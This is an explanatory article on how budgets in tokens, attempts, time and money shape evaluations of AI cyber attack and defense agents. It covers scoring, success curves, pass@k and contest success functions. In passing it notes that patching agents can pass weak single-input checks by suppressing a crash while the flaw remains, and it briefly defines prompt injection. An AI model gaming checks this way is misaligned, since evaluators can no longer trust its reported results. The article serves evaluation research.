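# Comparing AI Cyber Attack and Defense Across a Range of Budgets

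## What budgets limit, and how attack and defense are scored

Companies, universities and government institutes test how well AI systems attack and defend computer systems. Each test sets a budget, which limits how much text, time or money the AI may use or how many tries it gets. Suppose an AI attacker and an AI defender each get one million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model reads and writes), and the defender scores higher. The result shows only that this defender did better on its tasks than this attacker did on its own tasks at that limit. Whether it supports a broader conclusion about attack and defense depends on what each side could do with a million tokens, what counted as a success, and whether the defender would still have led with a tenth of the budget or fifty times as much.

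### Agents, runs and tokens

The AI systems in these tests are agents, meaning language models that act through tools. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. The model reads the task and proposes an action, usually a computer command. The scaffold runs the command inside a sealed-off machine, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which proposes the next action. A run is one attempt at a task, and it ends when the agent finishes, gives up or hits a limit.

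Tokens run out faster than a newcomer would expect because the scaffold resends the conversation with every call. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count everything the model reads (input), everything it writes (output) and its intermediate reasoning, so the same text counts again on every call. If each exchange adds 5,000 tokens, the total passes one million on the twentieth call, although the conversation itself is only 100,000 tokens long.

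A model's context window also limits how much text it can take in at once. The agent in this example would fill a 200,000-token window after forty calls and about four million tokens in total, and any budget above that would go unused. With context compaction, a model summarizes the earlier work when the conversation nears the limit, and the run continues from the summary. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), does this by default when the conversation fills 90% of the window, according to AISI's *Compaction*. A summary can omit a file path or a discovery that the agent needs later, so Inspect can also warn the model to save such details to files first.

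### Five kinds of budget

A token budget caps the amount of text. An attempt budget caps the number of separate runs at a task. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), a test of finding and repairing flaws, gives each agent four. Some tests separately cap the number of answers an agent may submit within one run. A tool-call budget caps actions. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) allows an agent investigating a security incident at most five web searches and three lookups of a domain name's past owners per question. A time budget caps the length of a run, which is one hour in *CWE-bench*. Evaluators have to decide whether waiting counts. AISI's *Setting Limits* separates total elapsed time from working time, which excludes delays such as a queue for the model. A money budget caps spending, and *Beyond Success Rate* sets the cap at $2.10 per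 task in most of its runs.

A token budget also leaves open how to divide the tokens. One million tokens can go to one long run or ten short ones. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a long run gives the agent room to notice and undo its mistakes. Several short runs raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

Equal limits in one unit seldom stay equal in another. The sample prices in AISI's documentation for Inspect are $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and $2 and $10 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Take a defender that mostly reads server logs and an attacker that keeps rewriting its attack code, and give each one million tokens. With no discount for repeated text, they pay:

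| Use of one million tokens | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender: 950,000 input, 50,000 output | $0.12 | $2.40 |
| Attacker: 700,000 input, 300,000 output | $0.22 | $4.40 |

When both sides use the same model, a million tokens cost the attacker nearly twice as much as the defender. If the attacker runs on Sonnet and the defender on Luna, the same number of tokens costs the attacker about 37 times as much. Discounts also change these figures, since both providers charge far less for input they have stored from an earlier call.

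Time and token use also don't always rise together. A defender that spends ten minutes recompiling a program to test a repair uses no tokens while it waits. Runs with the same time limit can also differ in cost. Under a one-hour limit, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues paid an average of $0.04 per run for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $3.87 for GPT-6 Astra. The number of tool calls can vary under the same spending cap. Kassianik and colleagues tested two models on the same set of attack tasks with a $2.10 cap, and GPT-5.5 averaged about 21 tool calls per run while DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged about 145. A matched budget, which sets the same limit for attacker and defender, is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the unit.

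### What counts as success for the attacker

Attacks are fairly easy to score. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call offensive success "self-certifying", because a working exploit is its own proof.

The most common task is capture-the-flag (CTF), a security exercise that the agent solves by finding a hidden string, the flag. Kassianik and colleagues use Cybench, which has 39 CTF tasks from professional competitions. The agent gets a command line and up to three submissions. A run scores one if a submission contains the flag and zero otherwise, with no credit for partial progress.

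In other tests, the attacker starts with a known flaw and must produce a working attack on it. *ExploitGym* (2026) has 898 such tasks, built from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the V8 browser engine and the Linux kernel. The evaluator can vary which protections the attacker faces.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent can try a multi-step attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Evaluators can report the average number of steps completed or the share of runs that reach the end. An agent that reliably completes 25 steps and then stalls scores well on the first measure and zero on the second. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the ranges as small, undefended networks on which the attacker already has a foothold, which makes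 them easier than most real targets in these respects.

### What counts as success for the defender

Defense is harder to score than attack because a defender can stop almost any attack by switching the service off. Evaluators therefore have to check both that the attack fails and that the software still works.

For patching, which means repairing a flaw in a program's code, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues write this as a product:

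R = S × F

S is 1 if the repaired program blocks the evaluators' exploits and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if the program still passes its functionality tests and 0 otherwise. The run passes only if R is 1. Scores depend heavily on how strict the two checks are. Many tests check a patch against a single input known to crash the program, so an agent can pass by suppressing that one crash while the flaw remains. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds further crashing inputs and compares the patched program's behavior on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired one. The looser, single-input check inflated the agents' success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average at the same budget.

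Information given to the defender at the start works like an uncounted addition to its budget. CWE-bench agents get the code and a description of the threats it faces, but they aren't told what the flaw is, where it is or how many places need repair. Agents in other tests get a bug report, a crashing input or even the file and line, each of which saves them tokens they would have used searching. The saving can be large. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), on the security of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), cites a patching score of 90.2% for GPT-5.2 when the evaluators told it which mechanism was broken.

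The same work scores detection separately, by counting how many of 120 known flaws an agent finds across 40 tasks. Detection is the least clearly defensive of these jobs, because attackers also need to find flaws.

An incident investigation starts after the attack. Kassianik and colleagues use Boss of the SOC v1, a public exercise from the software company Splunk for staff of security operations centers (SOCs), the teams that watch an organization's systems for intrusions. The agent searches the logs of a fictional company and answers 31 questions worth 10,300 points in all. A wrong answer reveals a hint, which reduces the points for a later correct answer. The final score is the share of points earned, including partial credit. Cybench gives no partial credit, so a defender's 80% of the points can't be compared directly with an attacker's 60% of the flags.

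Live contests come closest to a common scale. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran matches of 15 minutes on the training platform Hack The Box. Each of two teams had one attacking and one defending agent, and each team guarded a machine identical to its opponent's. The platform awards up to 300 points for captured flags and up to 200 for keeping the machine's services available. For their own comparison the researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent gained initial access, and they tried three definitions of a successful defense:

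- the defender patched at least one flaw;
- it did so and the services stayed fully available;
- it did both and the opponent never got in.

Defense had a statistically significant lead only under the loosest definition of a successful defense. The strictest definition also credits the defender when the attacker fails, so the score depends on both agents. The "identical conditions" are the same machines and time limit, but the defender starts with the administrator's password and the attacker with only a network address. That difference is realistic, but equal time does not offset it.

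Scores also depend on how a run is graded when its budget runs out midway. Inspect scores whatever the agent has produced, which AISI says nearly always counts as incorrect. Kassianik and colleagues fail any run that exceeds its cost cap. In CWE-bench, by contrast, the evaluators grade the code as it stands when the hour ends, so a defender that has made the repair but is still checking it can pass. The same cut-off can therefore be harsher on one side than on the other.

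### The case for one matched budget

Giving the attacker and defender equal budgets is appealing because it rules out extra tokens as the reason for one side's lead. If the defender had ten times the attacker's tokens, nobody could tell whether skill or the larger budget put it ahead. *AgentSecBench* (2026) applies the same principle to defenses against prompt injection, the planting of malicious instructions in text that an AI agent reads. It gives every defense the same attack, on the ground that a comparison means nothing if one defense faced a stronger attack than another.

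Equal budgets are also hard to abuse, because the evaluator has no ratio to choose once the unit is fixed. Real attackers and defenders surely spend different amounts, but an evaluator who tries to reflect that must pick a ratio, such as two to one or twenty to one. That choice can decide the result, and readers can't easily check whether it was made honestly.

Testing at many budgets is also expensive. Running eleven agents four times on each of CWE-bench's 250 tasks takes 11,000 runs of up to an hour each. Fresh runs at each of ten budgets would bring the total to 110,000. A single budget keeps the bill predictable and produces one number per agent, which other groups can try to reproduce and evaluators can track across generations of models. AISI caps its narrow cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens per task for this reason. The cap understates what the models can do, but AISI accepts this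 because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate the length of task at which they start to fail.

Testing at a single budget is enough for some purposes. For example, a company that will spend at most $2 per incident can learn what that money buys from a test at $2.

### What one budget leaves unknown

Caps on turns, tokens, time or spending keep tests "affordable and comparable", in the words of AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. But reading a capped result as a general statement about attack and defense assumes that a larger budget would not change it much. AISI illustrates how this assumption can fail with the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at two million tokens and might reach 30% at fifty million.

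An agent that runs out of tokens before finishing a task scores zero, whether it lacked the skill or was on the right track. This affects long tasks most. No model that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones" on fewer than 30 million tokens, so every attacker, however capable, would have scored zero in a match at one million tokens. The same budget may be plenty for a defender answering a question about a log file, in which case the defender's higher score partly reflects its shorter task.

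A test at one matched budget also doesn't show how attack and defense compare when the budgets are unequal, so a defender who expects a better-funded attacker learns little from it.

The alternative is a budget sweep, which measures success at many budgets. Plotting the results gives a success curve, which shows the share of runs that have succeeded by each budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is a lower bound on what the agent can do. If it has flattened, raising that budget would probably add little, at least with the same scaffold and rules, though McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time-out or a cap on turns can also flatten a curve. With a curve for each side, a reader can see whether the defender's lead at one million tokens also holds at a hundred thousand and at fifty million. Evaluators have drawn such curves mostly for attackers, and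 few have swept the budgets of both sides.

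## How a success curve is measured for one side

To draw a success curve, an evaluator can let each run continue up to one large cap and record how much budget the run had used when it first succeeded. This record is enough to tell whether the same run would have succeeded within any smaller budget, so the evaluator doesn't have to test the agent separately at each one.

### From run logs to a curve

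McFadyen and colleagues build the curve in two steps. Each run *i* gets a score sᵢ. On pass-or-fail tasks the score is 1 if any of the run's submissions was correct and 0 otherwise. The number κᵢ is how many tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. At a budget of *t* tokens, the run counts as

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the curve is the mean over all N runs:

S(t) = [S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)] / N

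A run therefore counts as zero until it succeeds and as its full score from then on. Take five invented runs of an attacker at one task, with a cap of 50 million tokens:

| Run | What happened | Counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| A | Found the flag at 2 million tokens | From 2 million |
| B | Found the flag at 8 million | From 8 million |
| C | Found the flag at 30 million | From 30 million |
| D | Gave up at 12 million | Never |
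| E | Was still working at 50 million | Never |

The curve is at zero below 2 million tokens, then steps up to 20% at 2 million, 40% at 8 million and 60% at 30 million, and stays at 60% until the cap. A test with a single budget would have given 40% at 10 million tokens or zero at 1 million. With hundreds of runs, the steps become so small that the curve looks smooth.

The horizontal axis shows the maximum budget for each run, and runs usually use less. With a cap of 50 million tokens, these five runs use 102 million in total, or about 20 million each on average, if each one stops when it succeeds.

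The curve can never fall, because a run keeps its credit once it has succeeded. This scoring favors agents that find a right answer and then abandon it. McFadyen and colleagues tested how much this matters by counting only the first or only the last submission, in runs where the agent never learned whether it was right. Success rates fell on most of their benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of changes to real software projects.

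Counting a success once any attempt has worked does little to distort an attacker's score, since a working exploit shows which attempt was right. But if a defender writes a sound patch and later overwrites it with a faulty one, the system is left open and the curve still counts a success. For patching, it is safer to score the code as it stands at each budget, even though the curve can then fall as the budget grows.

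### The slope at the cap

A curve that has flattened by the largest budget means something different from one that is still climbing. McFadyen and colleagues measure the difference with the slope over the last doubling:

slope = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the success rate in percent. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.30, converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If an agent succeeds in 40% of runs at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million, the slope is 3 / 0.30, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, the agent would succeed in about 53% of runs at 500 million tokens.

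McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak when the slope is below one point per tenfold increase, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks at a computer's command line, all six models they tested were still above that threshold at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench all six had flattened within 16,000. (The ten models in their data on AISI's CTF tasks were all still improving at 50 million.)

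The slope depends only on the runs that succeed between half the cap and the cap. In the invented example, only run C does, and the slope is 66 points per tenfold increase. If C had needed 24 million tokens instead of 30 million, the slope would have been zero. A slope based on so few runs is mostly luck. Even a reliable slope of zero applies only to the range tested. A curve that stops at 50 million tokens would not show that a group of hard tasks could be solved with 200 million tokens each.

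### Why the last point is a lower bound

Run E was unfinished when the cap stopped it, so the estimator counts it as a failure. Later successes could only raise the curve, so its height at the cap is a lower bound on the agent's success rate with more tokens. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the agent would probably score noticeably higher with a larger budget.

In the tests where McFadyen and colleagues told agents that an answer was wrong, 39% of the failed runs on TerminalBench had used up their tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Nearly all the other failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the agent submitted three equivalent answers in a row, at which point the scaffold stops the run. Raising the token cap on SWE-Bench Pro would therefore help very little, but a scaffold that pushed the agent toward a new approach might help more.

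*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) directly tested how a token cap affected its results. Its agents had to turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable artifacts, and many hit a limit of 5 million tokens. Some improved substantially when their runs continued past that limit, but they still did worse than the underlying model doing the work itself, so the cap explained only part of the shortfall.

### Prospective and retrospective caps

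A prospective cap stops the agent while it works. A retrospective cap is a lower limit that the evaluator applies to the log of a finished run. In the five-run example, the 50 million cap was prospective, and every other point on the curve comes from a retrospective cap.

Retrospective caps save a lot of money because the five runs give a result for every budget up to 50 million tokens, while prospective caps at just five budgets would take 25 runs. Replaying a log under a lower cap also compares each run with itself, so luck can't make the smaller budget look better. Kassianik and colleagues chose replay partly for this reason. They add up the spending in each finished run and mark the run as failed if the total passes $0.80 before it succeeds.

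However, replay can only estimate success rates at budgets up to the original cap. Kassianik and colleagues ran DeepSeek v4 Pro on their attack tasks with a cap of $0.75, set in advance. Replaying those runs at $0.80 gives the same 43.9% success rate, because no run was allowed to continue past $0.75. They warn that the unchanged rate is not evidence that a larger budget wouldn't help the model.

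For an attacker, the log only needs to record when the agent found the flag, but for a defender, it must let the evaluator recover the code as it stood at the lower cap. The agent may have finished a good patch long before submitting it.

A replay is valid only if the agent would have acted the same way under the lower limit. That is a reasonable assumption when the agent doesn't know its limit. Kassianik and colleagues kept their agents unaware of their cost and token budgets, so a replay at $0.80 is a fair estimate of a real test at $0.80. But the agents did know that they had only five web searches per question. A replay that allowed two would not be a fair estimate, because an agent that knew it had only two might have saved them for when they were more useful.

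The assumption fails for agents that are told their budget and plan around it. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that gives Claude models a running count of the tokens they have left, which they use to pace themselves and finish before the tokens run out. Such an agent might read a company's entire codebase before trying anything if it had five million tokens, but go straight to the login page if it had 200,000. If the longer run were cut off at 200,000 tokens, the agent would still be reading and would score zero.

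*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found this kind of shift in agents that search the web for answers. Agents that could see their remaining budget changed strategy depending on how much was left. Without that information, an agent used up its searches by brute force and failed. If an evaluator replays the logs of a budget-aware agent, the curve will probably be too low at small budgets, making the agent seem to need more tokens than it does. Running the agent afresh at each budget avoids this error.

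Those fresh runs, though, measure both how good the agent is at the task and how well it manages its budget. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five leading agents to predict at each step how much more budget they would need. Stronger agents were only somewhat better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35. The skill is useful, since stopping early when success looked unlikely saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs. *Agent in a Bottle* also traced part of its agents' shortfall to poor budget tracking. Bad pacing is a weakness that belongs in the score if a company will deploy the agent with a fixed allowance, but it mostly obscures what an attacker could do with more money.

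Token counts also differ between sources. McFadyen and colleagues count resent text again on every call, while Anthropic counts only new text, so a run that uses a million tokens by the first count may use only 100,000 by the second. Anthropic's budget is advisory, so the model can exceed it and the evaluator still needs a hard cap.

### Repeated attempts

An evaluator can also spend a budget on several runs at the same task. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* independent runs succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, then

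pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent's average success rate in single runs is not enough to calculate its success rate over several attempts. Suppose one agent has a 30% chance on every task. Its pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. A second agent has a 60% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. It also succeeds in 30% of single runs, but its pass@3 is 94% on the first half and zero on the second, which averages 47%. More attempts improve the first agent's chances on every task, but the second agent's only on the half it can solve.

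Evaluators therefore have to calculate pass@k for each task and then take the average. McFadyen and colleagues use the standard estimator. If *c* of *n* runs at a task succeeded, it gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. With ten runs and three successes, there are 120 possible groups of three. Of these, 35 contain no success, so pass@3 is 71%. Putting the observed 30% into the simpler formula gives 66%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

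Pass@k suits an attacker that can try again and see which attempt worked. A defender with three candidate patches has to choose one to install, but pass@3 counts a success if any of the three works, even if the defender chooses a bad one. Another language model may be able to make the choice. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a model that picked among an agent's answers recovered, on some benchmarks, much of the success lost when only one answer counts.

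### One long run or ten short ones

Ten runs cost more than one, so a fair comparison holds the total constant. McFadyen and colleagues compare a single run of, say, 10 million tokens with ten runs of one million each. They didn't start new runs for this. They cut their existing logs off at the shorter length, which is again a retrospective cap. A task counts as solved if any of the ten runs solves it. These are the averages over six models at the largest budget for each benchmark:

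| Benchmark | Largest total budget | One long run | Ten short runs | Gain in points | Total tokens at which ten runs lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10M | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | From about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5M | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | From about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10M | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5M–10M |
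| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10M | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9M–10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 30M | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23M–30M |

None of these are cyber tasks, and the comparison is between two ways of using the same model. But in this measured case, which method leads depends on the budget. On TerminalBench, an evaluator using one million tokens in total would find no advantage in ten short runs, but with 10 million would find them six points ahead.

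This is probably because each run needs enough tokens to make progress. A medical question takes a few thousand tokens to answer, so ten attempts fit into a small budget. On TerminalBench, the agent has to explore a system, run programs and correct its mistakes. If one million tokens are split across ten attempts, each attempt uses up its share quickly, especially when each call uses tokens on the whole conversation so far. A network attack is more like TerminalBench than HealthBench in this respect, though McFadyen and colleagues did not include their cyber data in this comparison.

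The averages also hide differences between models. On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run, even at the largest budget, although that result comes from only twelve problems.

The best split can also lie between one run and ten. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended problems, where there is always a better solution to look for. It rated the best solution so far at each budget on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. Repeated independent tries provide a baseline of 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because a batch with ten times as many tries as another is ten times as likely to contain the best try from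 the two combined.

Early in a session, several of the agents improved faster than they would have by starting afresh. By the largest budgets, all four were improving more slowly than that, so a new session would have been a better use of the next tokens. Liu and colleagues set the session length to the budget at which the two rates are equal. On one packing puzzle, this meant dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions, which did 264 points better than one long session and 355 points better than ten short ones. Those margins correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons.

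*Interaction Scaling* (2026) reports a sharper reversal on 15 hard coding tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. With 1,000 tokens, taking the best of several independent answers solved 80.0% of the tasks, while an agent that kept revising one answer in response to feedback solved 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, the revising agent led by 93.3% to 77.8%. The gap between the two methods shifted by almost 38 points, which is hard to attribute to chance even with so few tasks. The independent answers stopped improving well short of 100%, while the revising agent solved nearly all the tasks at 20,000 tokens.

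### Feedback on wrong answers

Telling an agent whether its answer was correct can change the whole curve. McFadyen and colleagues ran each of the five non-cyber benchmarks with and without this feedback. Without it, the agent got the same neutral acknowledgement after every submission. With it, the agent learned whether the submission was correct (on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended once it had fully solved the task. Either way, agents could keep submitting, and a standard message invited them to improve their answer or try something different.

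Resubmitting helped on every benchmark, even without feedback. Feedback clearly helped further on two of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, later submissions added 25.2 points to the success rate with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success.

Feedback also changed how much a larger budget helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The agents had no tools on that benchmark and couldn't check their own answers, so most of them ended up repeating the same answer without feedback but kept looking with it. Feedback didn't reduce the number of submissions that successful runs needed, which suggests that it helped through persistence rather than speed. On TerminalBench,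 where the agents could already run programs and look at the results, feedback mainly reduced the number of submissions needed to get most of the benefit, from 14 to 5.

AISI similarly reports that extra tokens seem to help most on tasks where agents can check their own work, and may help less where feedback is missing, late or unreliable.

Real attackers can often tell whether a step worked, such as when an exploit opens a command line on the target or a stolen password lets them log in. This makes it fairly realistic to tell an attacking agent when it has the wrong flag. Attackers still can't see some things, such as whether an intrusion has set off an alarm.

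A defender's feedback depends on the job. A defender that is repairing a known flaw and has an exploit for it can run the exploit against each new patch to see whether it still works, and run the program's own tests to see whether anything broke. These checks don't show whether a different exploit would get through. An analyst investigating a break-in gets even less feedback, because nobody tells it when it has blamed the wrong computer. In the Splunk exercise, however, a wrong answer brings a hint. If an evaluator tells both sides when they are wrong, the defender's curve will therefore usually overstate real performance more than the attacker's, because it includes help that a real defender wouldn't get.

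## What it means when attack and defense curves cross

A crossover is the budget at which the side that was behind on a stated measure draws level. To look for one, an evaluator plots the attacker's success curve and the defender's on the same axes. Take these invented scores:

| Tokens per run | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 million | 10% | 40% |
| 1 million | 30% | 50% |
| 10 million | 50% | 55% |
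| 100 million | 70% | 55% |

The attacker gains 20 points with every tenfold increase in tokens. The defender starts higher but gains less each time, and it stops improving at 10 million tokens. An evaluator who tested both sides only at 10 million tokens would report a five-point lead for defense. With the same two agents at 100 million tokens, attack would lead by 15 points.

We can locate the crossing by drawing straight lines between the points on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase covers the same distance. Above 10 million tokens, the attacker's score is 50 + 20 × log₁₀(t/10), with *t* in millions of tokens, and the defender's is 55. The scores are equal when log₁₀(t/10) is 0.25, at about 18 million tokens.

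If both sides instead spend the same amount of money, and the attacker's model costs a fifth as much per token, the attacker gets 5*d* million tokens for every *d* million the defender gets. The attacker then scores 30 + 20 × log₁₀(5d), or about 44 + 20 × log₁₀(d). Between 1 and 10 million tokens, the defender scores 50 + 5 × log₁₀(d). The two scores are equal, at 52%, when the defender has about 2.5 million tokens and the attacker about 12.6 million. When the defender has 10 million tokens, attack leads by 64% to 55%, whereas defense led by five points when both sides had 10 million tokens.

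The crossing point is also uncertain because the two curves meet at a shallow angle. If the evaluator ran the defender 100 times at each budget, chance would typically put a score of 55% off by about five points. Lowering the defender's whole curve by five points moves the crossing to 10 million tokens, and raising it by five moves the crossing to 32 million. The attacker's scores have errors too, so an accurate report would give a wide range for the crossing point.

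### When the two scores come from different tasks

A more serious problem is that reading the crossing as a tie assumes the attacker's 55% is equal to the defender's 55%. If the attacker was hunting for flags while the defender was repairing programs, there is no basis for equating the two scores. Suppose the evaluator uses easier patching tasks, on which the same defender scores ten points higher at every budget. The crossing moves from 18 million tokens to 56 million. With harder tasks, on which the defender scores ten points lower, it falls to 4.6 million. With tasks easy enough to add 16 points to the defender's score, the curves never cross in the tested range. The agents are the same in every case, so a crossing between separate tests is weak evidence about which side would win a real conflict.

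Scoring rules can have the same effect. In the live contests that Balassone and colleagues ran, the two stricter definitions of a successful defense lowered the defenders' success rate to 23.9% and 15.2%, and defense lost its statistically significant lead even though the matches were the same.

People also mean different things by one side being ahead. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several, including how much each side has to spend, how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are. It concludes that a verdict on which side the balance favors is probably not very useful. The curves can cross at a given budget on one of these measures but not on another.

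Each curve is still informative without a common scale. The hypothetical attacker is still improving on its tasks at 100 million tokens, while the defender stopped improving on its own tasks at 10 million.

### The success surface

Attack and defense can be measured on a common scale if the two agents face each other. The defender protects a system, the attacker tries to break into it, and the evaluator records whether the attacker gets in. The result is one score that depends on both budgets. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, write it as F(A, D), the expected success of an attacker investing A against a defender investing D. Economists call this kind of formula a contest success function. Plotting it against both budgets gives a success surface.

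Here is an invented one. Let the attacker's odds of success be

odds = a / (10√d)

where *a* and *d* are the two budgets in the same unit. Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance, and in general the chance is odds / (1 + odds).

| | Defender has 1 | Defender has 100 | Defender has 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker has 1 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Attacker has 100 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| Attacker has 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

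A test at one matched budget measures only one cell on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, while testing a range of matched budgets covers the whole diagonal, which here runs from 9% through 50% to 91%. The defender looks strong when both budgets are small and weak when both are large.

A contour joins all the pairs of budgets that give the attacker the same chance of success. The 50% contour here is a = 10√d, so the attacker needs 10 units against a defender with 1, 100 against 100, and 1,000 against 10,000. If the defender quadruples its budget, the attacker must double its own to keep the same chance. The diagonal alone doesn't show this trade-off.

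Garfinkel and Dafoe define two measures that correspond to these two ways of reading the surface. The "ratio-for-success" is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that reaches a given level of success. On the 50% contour, it is 0.1, 1 and 10 at the three defender budgets. "Success-from-a-ratio" is the attacker's success at a given ratio of the two investments, so with equal investments it follows the diagonal.

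They introduced these measures because older definitions in the study of war assumed that one ratio holds at every scale. By one such definition, the balance is 3:1 if an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender that spends $1 million. This definition assumes that $6 million is just enough to defeat a defender that spends $2 million, but the surface may not have that shape.

### When matched scaling changes nothing

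That assumption is built into the most common contest function. In the version that Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, discusses, the attacker's odds are

odds = (a/d)ᵐ

where *m* sets how strongly a lead in resources affects the outcome. Doubling both budgets leaves a/d unchanged, so the odds don't move. One side can still have a built-in advantage. If the odds are a/(4d), the attacker succeeds 20% of the time at every matched budget, and a matched sweep would come out as a flat line. In that world one matched budget would be as good as any other.

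Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya suggest in *Contest Functions* that economists favor the ratio form largely because this property makes the mathematics convenient. Convenience isn't evidence that cyber conflict has this property.

The ratio form has a plausible counterpart in the patching of known flaws. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws as a queue, which each flaw joins on discovery and leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. The queue's average length is the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a flaw stays in it. If AI tools double the arrival rate and halve the time each flaw stays open, the average number of open flaws doesn't change. If only the arrival rate increases, the queue gets longer.

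The two sides may also get different returns from their budgets. Suppose the attacker's odds are

odds = aᵅ / (c × dᵝ)

At a matched budget *b*, this becomes b^(α − β) / c. Raising both budgets together helps the attacker when α is larger than β, helps the defender when β is larger, and has no effect when they are equal. In the invented surface, α is 1 and β is ½. The surface belongs to a family of functions in which each side has its own formula for turning effort into strength. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) derives that family from two assumptions: more effort always raises a contestant's chances, and a contest among many contestants can be split into a contest between groups followed by one within the winning group.

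A matched sweep also can't show whether defensive spending works. A different surface with odds of √a/10, where the defender's budget has no effect, gives 9%, 50% and 91% at matched budgets of 1, 100 and 10,000, exactly as before. To tell the two surfaces apart, an evaluator has to hold one side's budget fixed while changing the other's.

Hirshleifer also proposed a form that depends on the difference between the budgets:

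chance = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Under the difference form with *k* at 0.04, an attacker with 10 units against a defender's 5 succeeds 55% of the time, while one with 100 against 50 succeeds 88% of the time. The simplest ratio form (*m* = 1) would give 67% in both cases, because the attacker has twice the defender's budget in each. Under the difference form, equal budgets always give 50%, but when budgets are unequal, increasing both in proportion helps the richer side.

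Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited something like an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form suited conflicts with refuges, imperfect information and tired victors. He also pointed out that under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits anything. That seems wrong for computer security, because a company that spends nothing on AI defense still has passwords and some sound code, which stop some attacks.

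### Attack first, defense later

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that growth on both sides often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Their cyber model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that the makers and users don't know about. The defender is everyone with an interest in patching the software, taken together. An attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw the defender has missed.

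The model assumes that

- the flaws one side finds have no bearing on which flaws the other side finds;
- no new flaws appear during the period;
- each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until it has found everything.

Let N be the number of flaws, and let one unit of effort find one flaw on average. The attacker finds A flaws, the defender has missed a share (N − D)/N of all flaws, and the expected number of zero-days is

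E[S] = A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither A nor D exceeds N. With ten flaws, this gives:

| Defender's effort | Zero-days for an attacker with equal effort | Attacker's effort needed for one zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | Impossible |

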